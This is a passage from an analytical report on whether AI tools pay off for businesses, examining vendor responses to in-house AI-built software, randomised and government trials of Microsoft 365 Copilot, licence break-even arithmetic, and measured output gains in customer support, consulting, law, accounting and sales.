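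The smaller firms that sell to accountants have had a similar experience. *Vendors aren't losing sleep over vibe-coding — yet* (Gaetano, 2026) found that AI-built applications were changing the relationship between accounting firms and their vendors but had had little effect on the market by July 2026.

Vendors give different reasons why customers will stay. Srini Tallapragada, Salesforce's president, told investors that companies try to build their own software and then find they can't make it reliable and secure enough. Knowing how many had tried would help in assessing this claim. In August, Benioff argued that AI models depend on customer-records software, and said that agents' use of Salesforce through two common types of connection had risen sixfold (Millward, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*). The increase is evidence that customers who use agents still need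 the records, but not that they need as many user licenses.

Workday's Aneel Bhusri told analysts that AI works with probabilities and can't yet be relied on to follow the same steps and get the same result every time (Reuters, 2026). That is a good reason not to have a language model calculate everyone's pay each month, but it doesn't count against having an agent write a payroll program, because a finished program gives the same answer to the same inputs, whoever wrote it. The need to keep up with changes in the law is a stronger argument for Workday.

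HubSpot's Yamini Rangan said the company would monitor, meter and charge for data that customers' agents take out to analyse elsewhere, The Information reported in April. Such charges protect revenue in the short run but also give customers a reason to leave. Jess Lampe, a technologist at Launch Consulting, told LeadDev that products that charge extra for access to data are now the most likely to face a review.

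### Too early, too small, or hidden in the price?

One explanation for the small number of replacements is that most customers haven't yet had the chance to leave. Suppose a vendor's customers all have three-year contracts, and a third come up for renewal each year. If 5% of the customers up for renewal leave to build their own software, the vendor loses only about 1.7% of its revenue in the first year. A vendor that is otherwise growing by 10% would report growth of a little over 8%, and nobody could tell why from its accounts.

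Large companies are also slow to change for reasons other than contracts. James Cortada, a historian of computing who used to work at IBM, told Kahn that businesses took most of a decade to move from their own servers to the cloud. Semafor's *Starbucks starts vibe coding enterprise stack* reports that Dara Khosrowshahi, who runs Uber, expects large companies to change slowly because they care more about getting things right. Starbucks's schedule fits this view. The project was public by July 2026, but even if it succeeds, it may not affect what Starbucks pays Microsoft until 2028.

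But existing contracts don't delay decisions about software a company hasn't bought yet. If building software were already better than buying it for most companies, new sales should have weakened first. McKinsey's 32% suggests that some did, though Salesforce's results are consistent with only a modest effect. PYMNTS also reports that spending on business software is on course to rise by 15% in 2026, to $1.4 trillion. That total includes AI products, so spending on older products may not be growing as fast.

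A more pessimistic view for builders is that companies will keep replacing only small tools. Cisco's presentation software and Harmonic's $20,000 product fit this view, as do the website and documentation tools that Warp, a maker of coding agents, dropped to save just over $10,000 a year. Retool's results also fit, since respondents most often named workflow automation (35%) and internal admin tools (33%) as at risk, ahead of customer records (25%).

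The small companies are the exception, since several have replaced their customer-records software, which is a system of record. The limit may therefore depend less on the type of software than on how complicated the company is. Amjad Masad of Replit says that many of its small and medium-sized customers build their own customer-records systems, while large ones want to build workflows and agents on top of the systems they have. Replit sells to both groups and has no obvious reason to play down what large companies are doing. Salesforce Ben reports that Bobby Mukherjee of Loka likewise told The Information that removing a vendor is a last resort and that building on top is usually smarter, although his consultancy presumably earns money from such work.

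If that's right, better agents would move the limit only slowly. A company like Greenleaf has to reproduce the habits of one office, while FedEx would have to reproduce rules from dozens of departments and countries, and many of those rules are probably unwritten.

The effect could also appear in prices instead of cancellations. FedEx's Vishal Talwar says that uncertainty about the future of software gives him leverage with vendors, and Starbucks is reviewing "every contract and service". EY avoided an expensive upgrade but remained an SAP customer. A survey of replacements would not record discounts or skipped upgrades.

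There is little sign yet that discounts are widespread. Gartner still found renewal price increases of 10–20% in early 2026, and Salesforce's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 21.3% to 22.8% in the year to October. Heavy discounting would normally lower the margin. But Salesforce could have offset discounts by cutting costs, and a vendor can raise prices for thousands of small customers while quietly giving discounts to the few that could credibly build a replacement.

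## Do office assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot save time, and does the saved time become output?

Many companies that keep their commercial software also pay for an AI assistant inside it, usually per user. These assistants save office workers some time, mostly on email. It is much less clear whether employers get more work done as a result, because the largest studies measured time but hardly measured output.

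### The largest randomised trial

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot among 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A lottery at each firm gave 3,684 of them a licence for six months, and the other 3,453 did not get one. Using the tool was optional. The researchers used activity logs from Outlook, Teams and Word to compare how each worker's activity had changed since before the trial with the change among colleagues at the same firm.

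The May 2025 version of the paper gives two estimates for each activity, one for everyone offered a licence and one for regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks.

| Activity | Average before the trial | Effect of being offered a licence | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email time per week | 11.7 hours | −1.3 hours | −3.6 hours |
| Email time outside working hours, per week | 2.2 hours | −0.3 hours | −0.8 hours |
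| Email conversations replied to, per week | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time in Teams meetings, per week | 5.2 hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Time from start to finish of a document with several authors | 288 hours | −42 hours | −73 hours |
| Documents completed per week | 0.76 | No clear change | No clear change |

The effect of being offered a licence is the intention-to-treat effect. Because regular users chose to use Copilot, the researchers estimated the effect on them indirectly. In simplified form, they calculated

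$$\text{effect on regular users}=\frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share of regular users with the offer}-\text{share without it}}$$

The second share is above zero because some workers who lost the lottery got a licence anyway. The published figures imply that the two shares differed by about 36 percentage points (1.3 hours divided by 3.6 hours).

This method attributes all the time saved to regular users, which is right only if occasional users saved none. Suppose that of 100 people offered a licence, 36 use it regularly and save 2 hours a week each, 44 use it occasionally and save 1.3 hours each, and 20 never open it. The average saving across all 100 is about 1.3 hours. Dividing that by 0.36, the share who are regular users, again gives 3.6 hours, although the regular users saved only 2.

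Dillon and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025 and now report that, in the second half of the trial, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot spent two fewer hours a week on email. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week* gives that cut as about 17% and the effect of the offer as 1.4 hours, or 12%. The effect of the offer has barely changed, so the fall in the figure for users from 3.6 hours to 2 probably comes mostly from counting occasional users as users. The 2-hour figure is the better one to quote, though the 3.6-hour figure still circulates.

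### What counts as email time?

A two-hour drop in email time may overstate the time saved on reading and writing. In the May version, an email session continues as long as the worker opens another message within 15 minutes. Someone who reads one-minute messages at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20 has therefore spent at least 20 minutes on email by this measure. If Copilot's summaries lead that person to read all three together at 9:20, recorded email time falls by more than 15 minutes, even though the reading still takes three minutes.

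An earlier analysis of the trial, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), counted only the time spent reading messages, which averaged three hours a week. People offered Copilot saved 12 minutes a week, and those who used it at least once a week saved half an hour. The analysis also covered fewer firms, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the later ones, which include time spent writing replies. Still, the gap between 12 minutes and 1.3 hours is large, and bundling messages together probably accounts for part of it.

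Bundling could still be valuable because it leaves longer stretches without interruption. Regular users gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes with no email activity. The researchers call this concentration time, but they can't tell from the logs whether anyone was concentrating.

### Why meetings didn't change

People used Copilot most often in Teams, where it can summarise a whole meeting, or just the last ten minutes for a latecomer. Yet they spent as long in meetings as before. Dillon and colleagues suggest that a worker can reorganise an inbox alone but needs colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. At the time, Microsoft sold each firm at most 300 licences, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

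If coordination is the obstacle, workers with more colleagues who had Copilot licenses should have changed their meetings more, but the researchers found no significant difference. However, even in that group, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, so the trial is weak evidence about what would happen at a company that gives it to everyone.

The average also does not show differences between firms. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* found as many firms where meeting time fell significantly as where it rose.

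Use of Copilot varied even more. Depending on the firm, licence holders used it in 6.3% to 75% of weeks, the range given earlier. The firm a person worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use, earlier work habits 12%, and industry less than 5%. The researchers suspect that training and management caused the differences between firms, but they had no data on either. All 66 firms had volunteered for the trial, so even an interested company can end up with licences that few people use.

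### Microsoft's role and the missing output

Microsoft's marketing team recruited the firms, the data came from Microsoft's products, and three of the four researchers worked for the company. Dillon and colleagues say that Microsoft reviewed the paper for privacy but that they had full discretion over the results. The paper reports no clear effect on meetings or the number of documents, so Microsoft is unlikely to have suppressed bad news. A more serious concern is that firms may have picked employees who were especially likely to benefit.

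The researchers acknowledge that the trial doesn't measure productivity. The logs record how long a document took, but not whether it was good or led to a sale. For most participants, email was overhead on their main job. The closest measure of output is the number of completed documents, which didn't clearly rise. Output could still have risen, because a salesperson might have spent the extra two hours visiting customers, which the logs wouldn't record.

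### The British government's three evaluations

Press accounts often confuse the British government's evaluations of Copilot. Resultsense (2025), for example, attributes a saving of 26 minutes a day to the Department for Business and Trade (DBT), but the figure comes from a larger trial across government. DBT was one of the 12 organisations in that trial (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*), so the mistake is easy to make.

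**The cross-government trial** gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees from October to December 2024. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports a saving of 26 minutes a day, which would add up to 13 working days a year. The figure comes from a survey in which employees picked a range for the time they saved each day, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. The analysts used the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. The trial had no comparison group.

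Only 36% of licence holders (7,115 people) answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener on Copilot than the rest. Of those who answered, 2% had never used Copilot, while about 20% of licence holders with usage data were inactive in a given month. If everyone who didn't answer saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes. The answers may also be wrong, since the experienced developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI had made them faster.

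**The DBT evaluation**, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025), covered the department's own 1,000 licences and used more detailed evidence. For a week, 300 employees kept usable diaries of how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then adjusted the answers, counting all the time spent on a task as a loss if the employee hadn't used Copilot's output or had done the task only because they had Copilot.

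| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising a meeting | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Making a presentation | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The adjustment for unused output makes sense, but the one for extra tasks is too harsh, because some of those tasks may be worth doing. An official who summarises a report they would otherwise not have read spends more time but may give better advice.

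The adjusted savings come to about two hours a week per person, or roughly 24 minutes a day, when each task is weighted by how often it appeared in the diaries. This is quite close to the result of the cross-government survey, although both depend on people's own estimates of how long work would have taken.

The department found no robust evidence that the saved time improved productivity. This leaves the effect on output unknown, though some articles present it as evidence that Copilot didn't work. The evaluators explain that productivity gains weren't a key aim and that they collected little data on them. They interviewed only six colleagues without Copilot, who hadn't noticed an improvement.

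The evaluators also watched 11 employees do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for slides made without Copilot. Copilot users were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, and hardly any faster at writing emails. With so few people, differences in skill could explain much of the results.

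The Department for Work and Pensions gave Copilot to more than 3,500 staff from October 2024 and evaluated it between January and March 2025. The three main measures in its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft Copilot 365 Trial* (2026), are time saved per day, job satisfaction and quality of work. The amount of work staff completed wasn't a main measure, although the department could have counted, for example, the benefit claims it processed.

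These studies all tested versions of Copilot from between late 2023 and early 2025. Some participants in the cross-government trial tried early Copilot agents, which had trouble identifying the documents they had used for an answer. Newer agents can do far more of a task alone, so they may now save more time, but their mistakes may also do more harm. The randomised trial of Claude Code with social scientists, described earlier, tested a much newer tool and also found that participants started more work without finishing more.

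### When does a licence pay for itself?

Suppose a licence costs $30 a month and an hour of an employee's time costs the company $60. If the employee saves 26 minutes on each of 20 working days, the total is 520 minutes, which costs the company $520. The licence pays for itself if about 6% of the saved time, or a minute and a half a day, becomes useful output. In general, the share that has to become output is

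$$c=\frac{P}{w\,h}$$

where $P$ is the monthly price of the licence, $w$ is the cost of an hour of work and $h$ is the number of hours saved each month. The next table shows how the answer depends on which measurement of time a company believes.

| Measurement | Hours saved in 20 working days | Cost of those hours | Share that must become output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government survey, 26 minutes a day | 8.7 | $520 | 6% |
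| The same survey, if people who didn't answer saved nothing | 3.1 | $185 | 16% |
| Copilot trial, all email time, everyone offered a licence | 5.6 | $336 | 9% |
| Copilot trial, reading time only, everyone offered a licence | 0.8 | $48 | 63% |

The threshold in the last row is probably too high, because it counts only the time Copilot saves on reading email. But it shows that a licence isn't certain to pay for itself. The threshold doubles if an hour of work costs $30 instead of $60.

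Learning to use the tool also takes time. In the DBT evaluation, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it. Those two hours cost $120, as much as four months of the licence. Spread over a year, that cost raises the share in the first row from 6% to 8%. People who like a tool also spend more time learning it, so the training may not have caused the extra satisfaction.

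Unused licences matter more. If a company buys 100 licences at $30 a month each and only 50 people use them, each user's savings have to cover $60 a month. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people use generative AI in many occupations, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. The trial's figures for everyone offered a licence already include people who didn't use it, while the survey's figure of 26 minutes mostly leaves them out.

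None of these studies measured the share of saved time that became output, so the most important number in the calculation is a guess. Even so, the 6% requirement may well be easy to meet.

### Where does the saved time go?

Saving 26 minutes of an employee's day doesn't by itself save the company money, because it still pays for the whole day. The company gains if the employee does more or better work, or if it can pay for fewer hours.

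A company can't easily cut paid hours when each employee saves only a little time. Twenty-six minutes is 5.4% of an eight-hour day, so it takes about 18 people to free up one full-time job. The company can leave one vacancy unfilled if all 18 process claims from the same queue, but not if they are a mix of lawyers, accountants and designers. Each person's 26 minutes may also be split into gaps of a few minutes after several meetings that are hard to use for demanding work.

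Employees keep some of the time they save. In the May version of the Copilot trial, 0.3 of the 1.3 hours saved on email, or almost a quarter, was outside working hours, and most of that was probably returned to people's personal time. Some DBT staff used the time they saved for more strategic work, while others attended training or took a lunchtime walk. This is consistent with the Bank of Korea survey described at the start, in which the time people saved was almost unrelated to the change in their output.

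Better working conditions can still be worth paying for. Sixty percent of the DBT diarists reported that Copilot had increased their job satisfaction. Neurodivergent staff were more satisfied with it than others, and one employee with ADHD felt that it had "levelled the playing field". An employee with a hearing disability could relax in meetings without worrying about missing something. If replacing an employee costs $20,000, a $360 annual licence would pay for itself by reducing that person's chance of leaving in a given year by 1.8 percentage points, but none of these studies tested whether Copilot has that effect.

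AI can also lengthen the working day. Jiang and Park found that hours rose most in competitive labour and product markets, where workers have little bargaining power and the gains go to firms or their customers. zhannahamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* describes a study in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed 200 workers at a technology company for eight months. Their work became more demanding as they took on a wider range of tasks and did more of them at once. That may well have increased their output, but the researchers warned that the workers couldn't keep up the pace.

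These findings are broadly compatible with those from Britain and Korea. A civil servant with a fixed workload can take a walk after finishing a task early, while someone competing for a promotion may start another task. The share of saved time that becomes output therefore probably depends at least as much on the job and the manager as on the assistant.

### When one person's saving costs others time

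An assistant can also save its user time by passing work on to others. In the DBT's observed tasks, Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner but made far more mistakes. If five colleagues each spend two minutes puzzling over an error in those slides, they lose ten minutes. The person who made the slides will still report saving eight minutes, and researchers surveying licence holders will count that as a success.

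Long emails cause the same problem even when they contain no errors. Suppose Copilot saves someone five minutes on an announcement but makes it longer, so each of 40 recipients needs another 15 seconds to read it. The recipients lose ten minutes in total. They may then use Copilot to summarise the announcement, which reduces the loss but adds another chance of a mistake.

Checking Copilot's output before sending it helps, but it takes time. DBT diarists reported that checking took longer than usual for 30% of presentations, though it took less time for 51% of emails. Over the whole pilot, 22% said they had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact and 43% said they hadn't, though some of that 43% may have passed on errors without knowing it.

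Dillon and colleagues detected no negative effects on the coworkers of people with Copilot, but few people in each firm had a licence, so any one coworker would have received little AI-written material. Any harm could be greater in a company where everyone uses an assistant.

### How could a company test this itself?

A large company can measure what these studies missed if many of its staff do similar work. An insurer with 600 claims handlers, for example, already knows how many claims each handler settles in a month and how many of those it later has to reopen. The number settled measures output, and the number reopened shows whether handlers are going faster by making more mistakes.

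The insurer should choose both measures, and the date it will analyse them, before anyone receives a licence. Otherwise it may look at 20 measures afterwards and report the one that improved most. Time saved, satisfaction and the number of prompts can help explain a result, but they can't replace a measure of output.

A lottery then decides who gets a licence first. If the insurer wants everyone to have one eventually, it can give licences to a random third of the handlers in January, another third in April and the rest in July. Until July, it can compare handlers who have licences with those still waiting. If handlers work closely together, the lottery should choose whole teams, so that a team can change its meetings and a colleague's poor summaries don't affect the comparison group. Choosing teams makes the result less precise, because members of a team tend to have good and bad months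 together.

The analysis has to include everyone offered a licence, even those who never open the tool. The study should also record which other AI tools people use. In the Copilot trial, workers without a licence could still use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding Copilot to the tools workers already had.

The biggest practical problem is the number of people needed. For a simple comparison of two groups, a common rule of thumb is

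$$n=\frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people in each group, $s$ is the standard deviation of output between people, and $d$ is the gain the company wants to detect, both as percentages of average output. This gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. If $s$ is 20%, the numbers for a saving of 26 minutes a day are as follows:

| Share of the saved time that becomes output | Gain in output | People needed in each group |
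|---|---|---|
| All of it | 5.4% | About 220 |
| Half | 2.7% | About 870 |
| 6%, enough to pay for the licence | 0.3% | About 65,000 |

The insurer can therefore find out whether nearly all the saved time becomes output, but not whether output rises just enough to cover the cost of the licence. If handlers' output before the trial has a correlation of 0.8 with their output during it, adjusting for the earlier output means the company needs only about 36% as many people. A gain of 2.7% is then measurable with 600 handlers, but detecting a gain of 0.3% would still take more than 20,000 in each group.

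A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore be no reason to cancel the licences. If the insurer estimates a 1% gain, with an interval from a 1% loss to a 3% gain, the licence may be worth several times its price or may be making things worse. The insurer should decide in advance what it will do if the result is this uncertain. At $60 an hour, a month of an employee's time costs $9,600, so a $30 licence adds only 0.3% to the cost of employing them. Licences for 600 people cost $216,000 a year, which is enough to justify a careful test but small next to the cost of a fall in the quality of their work.

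The insurer could learn more by adding a third group, whose managers also plan how to use the saved time. They might assign each handler an extra claim a week, or move one person in 18 to the backlog. If output rises in that group but not among people who only got a licence, the time savings were real and the company had not been using them.

The oven company has too few salespeople for these measurements. With 15 in each group and the same spread in output, a simple comparison could reliably detect only gains of about 21% or more. Licences for all 30 would cost $10,800 a year. The company would do better to look for trials at larger companies with similar sales teams, buy a few licences for the people with the most paperwork, and cancel any that go unused.

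## In which other jobs have assistants raised measured output?

Output is easier to count in some jobs than in most office work. A support desk records how many problems each person solves, and a shop records its sales. Several studies of such jobs found that AI raised output as well as saving time. Most of these studies tested models from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than today's, so they are a poor guide to the current size of the effect.

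### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. Their assistant, which used an early GPT model from OpenAI, read each chat with a customer and suggested replies that the worker could send, edit or ignore. The company introduced it to different workers at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it.

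Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was about 30% among less skilled and less experienced workers. After two months in the job, workers with the assistant did as well as those without it who had been there for more than six months. The most skilled workers became only slightly faster, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant spread the best workers' habits to everyone else. After it arrived, weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. Workers also kept some of their gain when the software broke down, especially if they had followed its advice closely before, which suggests that they had learned something and weren't just copying. The best workers also began to follow the suggestions more, which in the long term could leave fewer original answers for future versions to learn from.

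A later trial at the online retailer Alibaba found a much smaller gain in speed. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 support workers with less than a year's experience. For four weeks in early 2024, a randomly chosen group was offered an assistant that identified the customer's problem and proposed a solution. This group identified problems 7.9% faster, but that step took only 36 seconds of a chat that lasted nearly eight minutes. Whole chats became 1.1% shorter, or about five seconds.

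Customers gave slightly better ratings, but they came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, the same share as before. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on refunds and exchanges hadn't changed, so the assistant couldn't offer customers anything new. A company that counted only closed chats or ratings would have concluded that its service had improved, although it wasn't solving more problems.

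Low use explains part of the difference from the 15% gain in the earlier study. Alibaba's workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of chats. But the estimated saving was only 4.1% even for someone who went from never using the assistant to using it in every chat. The work was also simpler than technical support for business software, so an assistant could add less.

Ni and colleagues divided the Alibaba workers into fifths by their earlier customer ratings. Access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale in the bottom fifth but lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. Repeat contacts in the top fifth also rose by almost one percentage point. One possible reason, based on the chat records, is that the best workers seem to have spent more time in other customers' chats when they used the assistant, and they took 9% longer to reply.

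The figure for the bottom fifth is probably too high, because some people had low earlier ratings through bad luck and would have recovered without AI. Comparing them with unassisted workers who started equally low should remove this effect, but the five groups' effects average about 0.16 points, almost four times the 0.04 the study reports for everyone. Part of the difference may arise because some groups received fewer ratings, and part may be recovery from bad luck.

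### Consulting and product development

Consultants rarely repeat the same task many times a day, so studies of their work usually rely on graders. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The journal version is recent, but the consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4.

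About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked about 25% faster and received quality scores 32% higher on average. The quality gain was smaller, at 12–14%, when people trained in design graded just the creativity of the shoe ideas.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The researchers had designed this task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The spreadsheet pointed to one answer, but details in the interview notes pointed to another. Without AI, 84% of consultants chose correctly. With AI, 71% did, and among those who also received a short course in writing prompts, only 60% did.

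People who used AI also finished this task 18–30% sooner, so anyone measuring only time saved would have concluded that AI helped. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI users' recommendations as clearer and more persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judges a report by how well it reads could therefore reward the people who made the mistake.

The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would fail, so the result doesn't show how often consultants face such tasks. Today's models might well solve this one. The more lasting problem is that the consultants couldn't tell which kind of task they had, even though both resembled their normal work.

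*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with AI at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees each spent a day developing product ideas for problems from the company's own business. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 tool. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

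| Who wrote the proposal | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal past about 64% of those written by one person without AI. One employee with AI did at least as well as two without it, which would be a large rise in output per hour if the scores measure what matters. Pairs gained less from AI, and their improvement over pairs without it wasn't statistically significant.

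However, the scores measure the quality of a proposal, not whether the product sold. People working alone with AI also wrote proposals more than twice as long, which may have impressed the evaluators. AI improved the ideas people started with but didn't help them choose among those ideas. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI.

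### Accounting and law

Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied accountants using a survey of 277 people and records from 79 small and mid-sized firms with AI-based accounting software. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Early evidence on human + Ai in accounting* (2025), AI users supported 55% more clients a week, closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as talking to clients.

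This survey is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because busy accountants have more reason to adopt AI. Accountants reported their own client numbers and hours, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. AI users reported 21% more billable hours, so some of their extra clients may reflect more work. If the client and hours figures describe the same people, AI users had about 28% more clients per billable hour.

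In law, a newer experiment measured accuracy as well as speed. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a court can rule against them by default, but only if the company suing has met certain requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend about four minutes checking each case, and the files average 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases that the court had approved. The audit found that the court should have rejected 4% of them outright.

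They then built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the evidence in the original documents. In a controlled study of 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching. Court staff have less time than the students had, so the assistant might help them even more. But staff with only four minutes might also accept its answer without reading the evidence.

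Newer models have improved legal drafting. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an early trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that law students using GPT-4 worked much faster but produced work of hardly better quality. Schwarcz and others later tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that, among 127 students, both tools substantially improved quality on four of six assignments and saved time on nearly all six.

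A legal case requires more than a good draft. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the leading system fully completed about a quarter of the matters in one legal benchmark in October, and that no model fully completed any matter in another. Both benchmarks give no credit for a matter if the model fails any requirement, so the models may have done much of the work correctly, but a lawyer would have to find the errors.

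### Sales

The largest trial of a recent system comes from a company that sells it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested Javo, an AI sales agent that talks to visitors on shopping and travel websites. From May to September 2026, the trial randomly assigned each of 14.8 million visitors on 100 sites to no agent, Javo, or an agent that used a leading general-purpose model. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

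Tannenbaum also reports that 11.26% of visitors who engaged with Javo bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with human sales staff, and that a conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. This comparison is less reliable than the revenue result because none of the trial's three randomised groups was served by people, and visitors who choose to talk to a person may differ from those who talk to a machine. Javo does the selling itself, so the trial shows what a company might gain by using fewer salespeople, not by helping the ones it has.

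Adding AI to online retail doesn't always raise sales. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, by Fang, Yuan and colleagues, reports randomised experiments on seven parts of a large retail platform in 2023 and 2024, including product descriptions and a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. The effects on sales ranged from zero to 16.3%, depending on how much AI added to what the platform already did. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a later version of the study, describes these as short-run effects because most of the experiments were brief.

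These trials all involve online shoppers. The oven company would learn more from a trial of staff who use AI during a sale, because its salespeople negotiate with restaurants. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a plan for such a trial at a large technology company. The trial would give randomly chosen sales and support staff a set of AI tools, including one that listens to calls, and measure how often they win a sale.

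### What do the successful cases have in common?

In many of the successful cases, people repeat similar tasks, can quickly recognise a good result, and get the AI's help where they already work. The table compares this pattern with the results, including those of a trial with small business owners in Kenya.

| Case | Repeated task | Good result quick to recognise | Help inside the usual workflow | Result |
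|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for business software | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15% more problems resolved per hour |
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slightly faster, no fewer repeat contacts, best workers worse |
| Court review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faster and more accurate |
| Online retail | Yes | Yes | Yes | From no change to 16.3% more sales |
| Shoe tasks at BCG | No | No | No | Faster and better |
| Advice for Kenyan business owners | No | No | No | No clear average gain |

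The pattern has exceptions. Alibaba's best workers did worse even though it had all three features, and the BCG consultants did much better on the shoe tasks with none of them. Even within customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on relatively rare problems, probably because workers already knew how to handle the common ones.

The form of the help can matter too. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut task time by 30%, while AI summaries saved no time and didn't improve quality. Both were available when the students needed them.

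The pattern also partly reflects how researchers choose what to study. Output is much easier to measure on a support desk than in a strategy department, so many of the measured successes will come from support desks even if AI helps both equally.

A better predictor may be whether the AI's suggestion is usually better than what the person would have done alone, and whether the person can tell when it isn't. This would explain why weaker support workers gained and the best ones didn't, and why the consultants failed on the brand task. Newer models should make the better suggestion more often. But if their mistakes become rarer and more convincing, people may find them harder to notice.

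### Do novices still gain most?

The early support and law studies found the largest gains among less skilled people, as did the field experiments with developers. People often cite the BCG study for the same result, because consultants in the bottom half improved by 43% and those in the top half by 17%. But these figures measure how much AI users' scores rose between a first task done without AI and a later one done with it. Some people in the bottom half had done unusually badly on the first task and would have improved anyway, so the true difference between the halves is probably smaller.

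A newer experiment found a similar pattern between people with different levels of education. In late 2025, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to study several sources on a business problem and write a reply to their boss. They randomly assigned who could use GPT-4.1. The more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, and 0.14 higher with it.

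Participants then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used it did no worse than the others, and the less educated group did slightly better, so they hadn't passed on the AI's answer without understanding it. However, the task required no knowledge of a particular company or profession, so experienced workers would have less of an advantage on it than in their own jobs.

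Other studies found no advantage for novices. At Procter & Gamble, people who rarely developed products gained 0.32 standard deviations from working alone with AI, while those who did so regularly gained 0.43, though the difference could be due to chance. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that the most experienced accountants used AI most effectively.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* reports that in the Kenyan trial, access to an AI adviser widened the gap between stronger and weaker business owners. It raised revenue and profits by 15% for owners already doing well and lowered them by nearly 10% for those who were struggling. The weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to reject it. A shop owner may not find out for months that a suggestion was bad, while a support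 worker can often tell from the customer's reply.

Skill in using AI may also matter more than skill in the subject. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with traditional materials. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained most from AI. People who were good at getting useful answers from it and checking them gained the most, while some who lacked this skill gained nothing or did worse.

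The advantage for novices therefore probably persists on well-defined tasks that the AI usually gets right, but it isn't a general rule. None of these studies of skill tested late-2026 models. A support desk that adopts an AI assistant could start with its newest staff. Before giving the assistant to all its best staff, the desk could compare their ratings and repeat contacts with and without it.

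## Do the gains show up in company results and national statistics?

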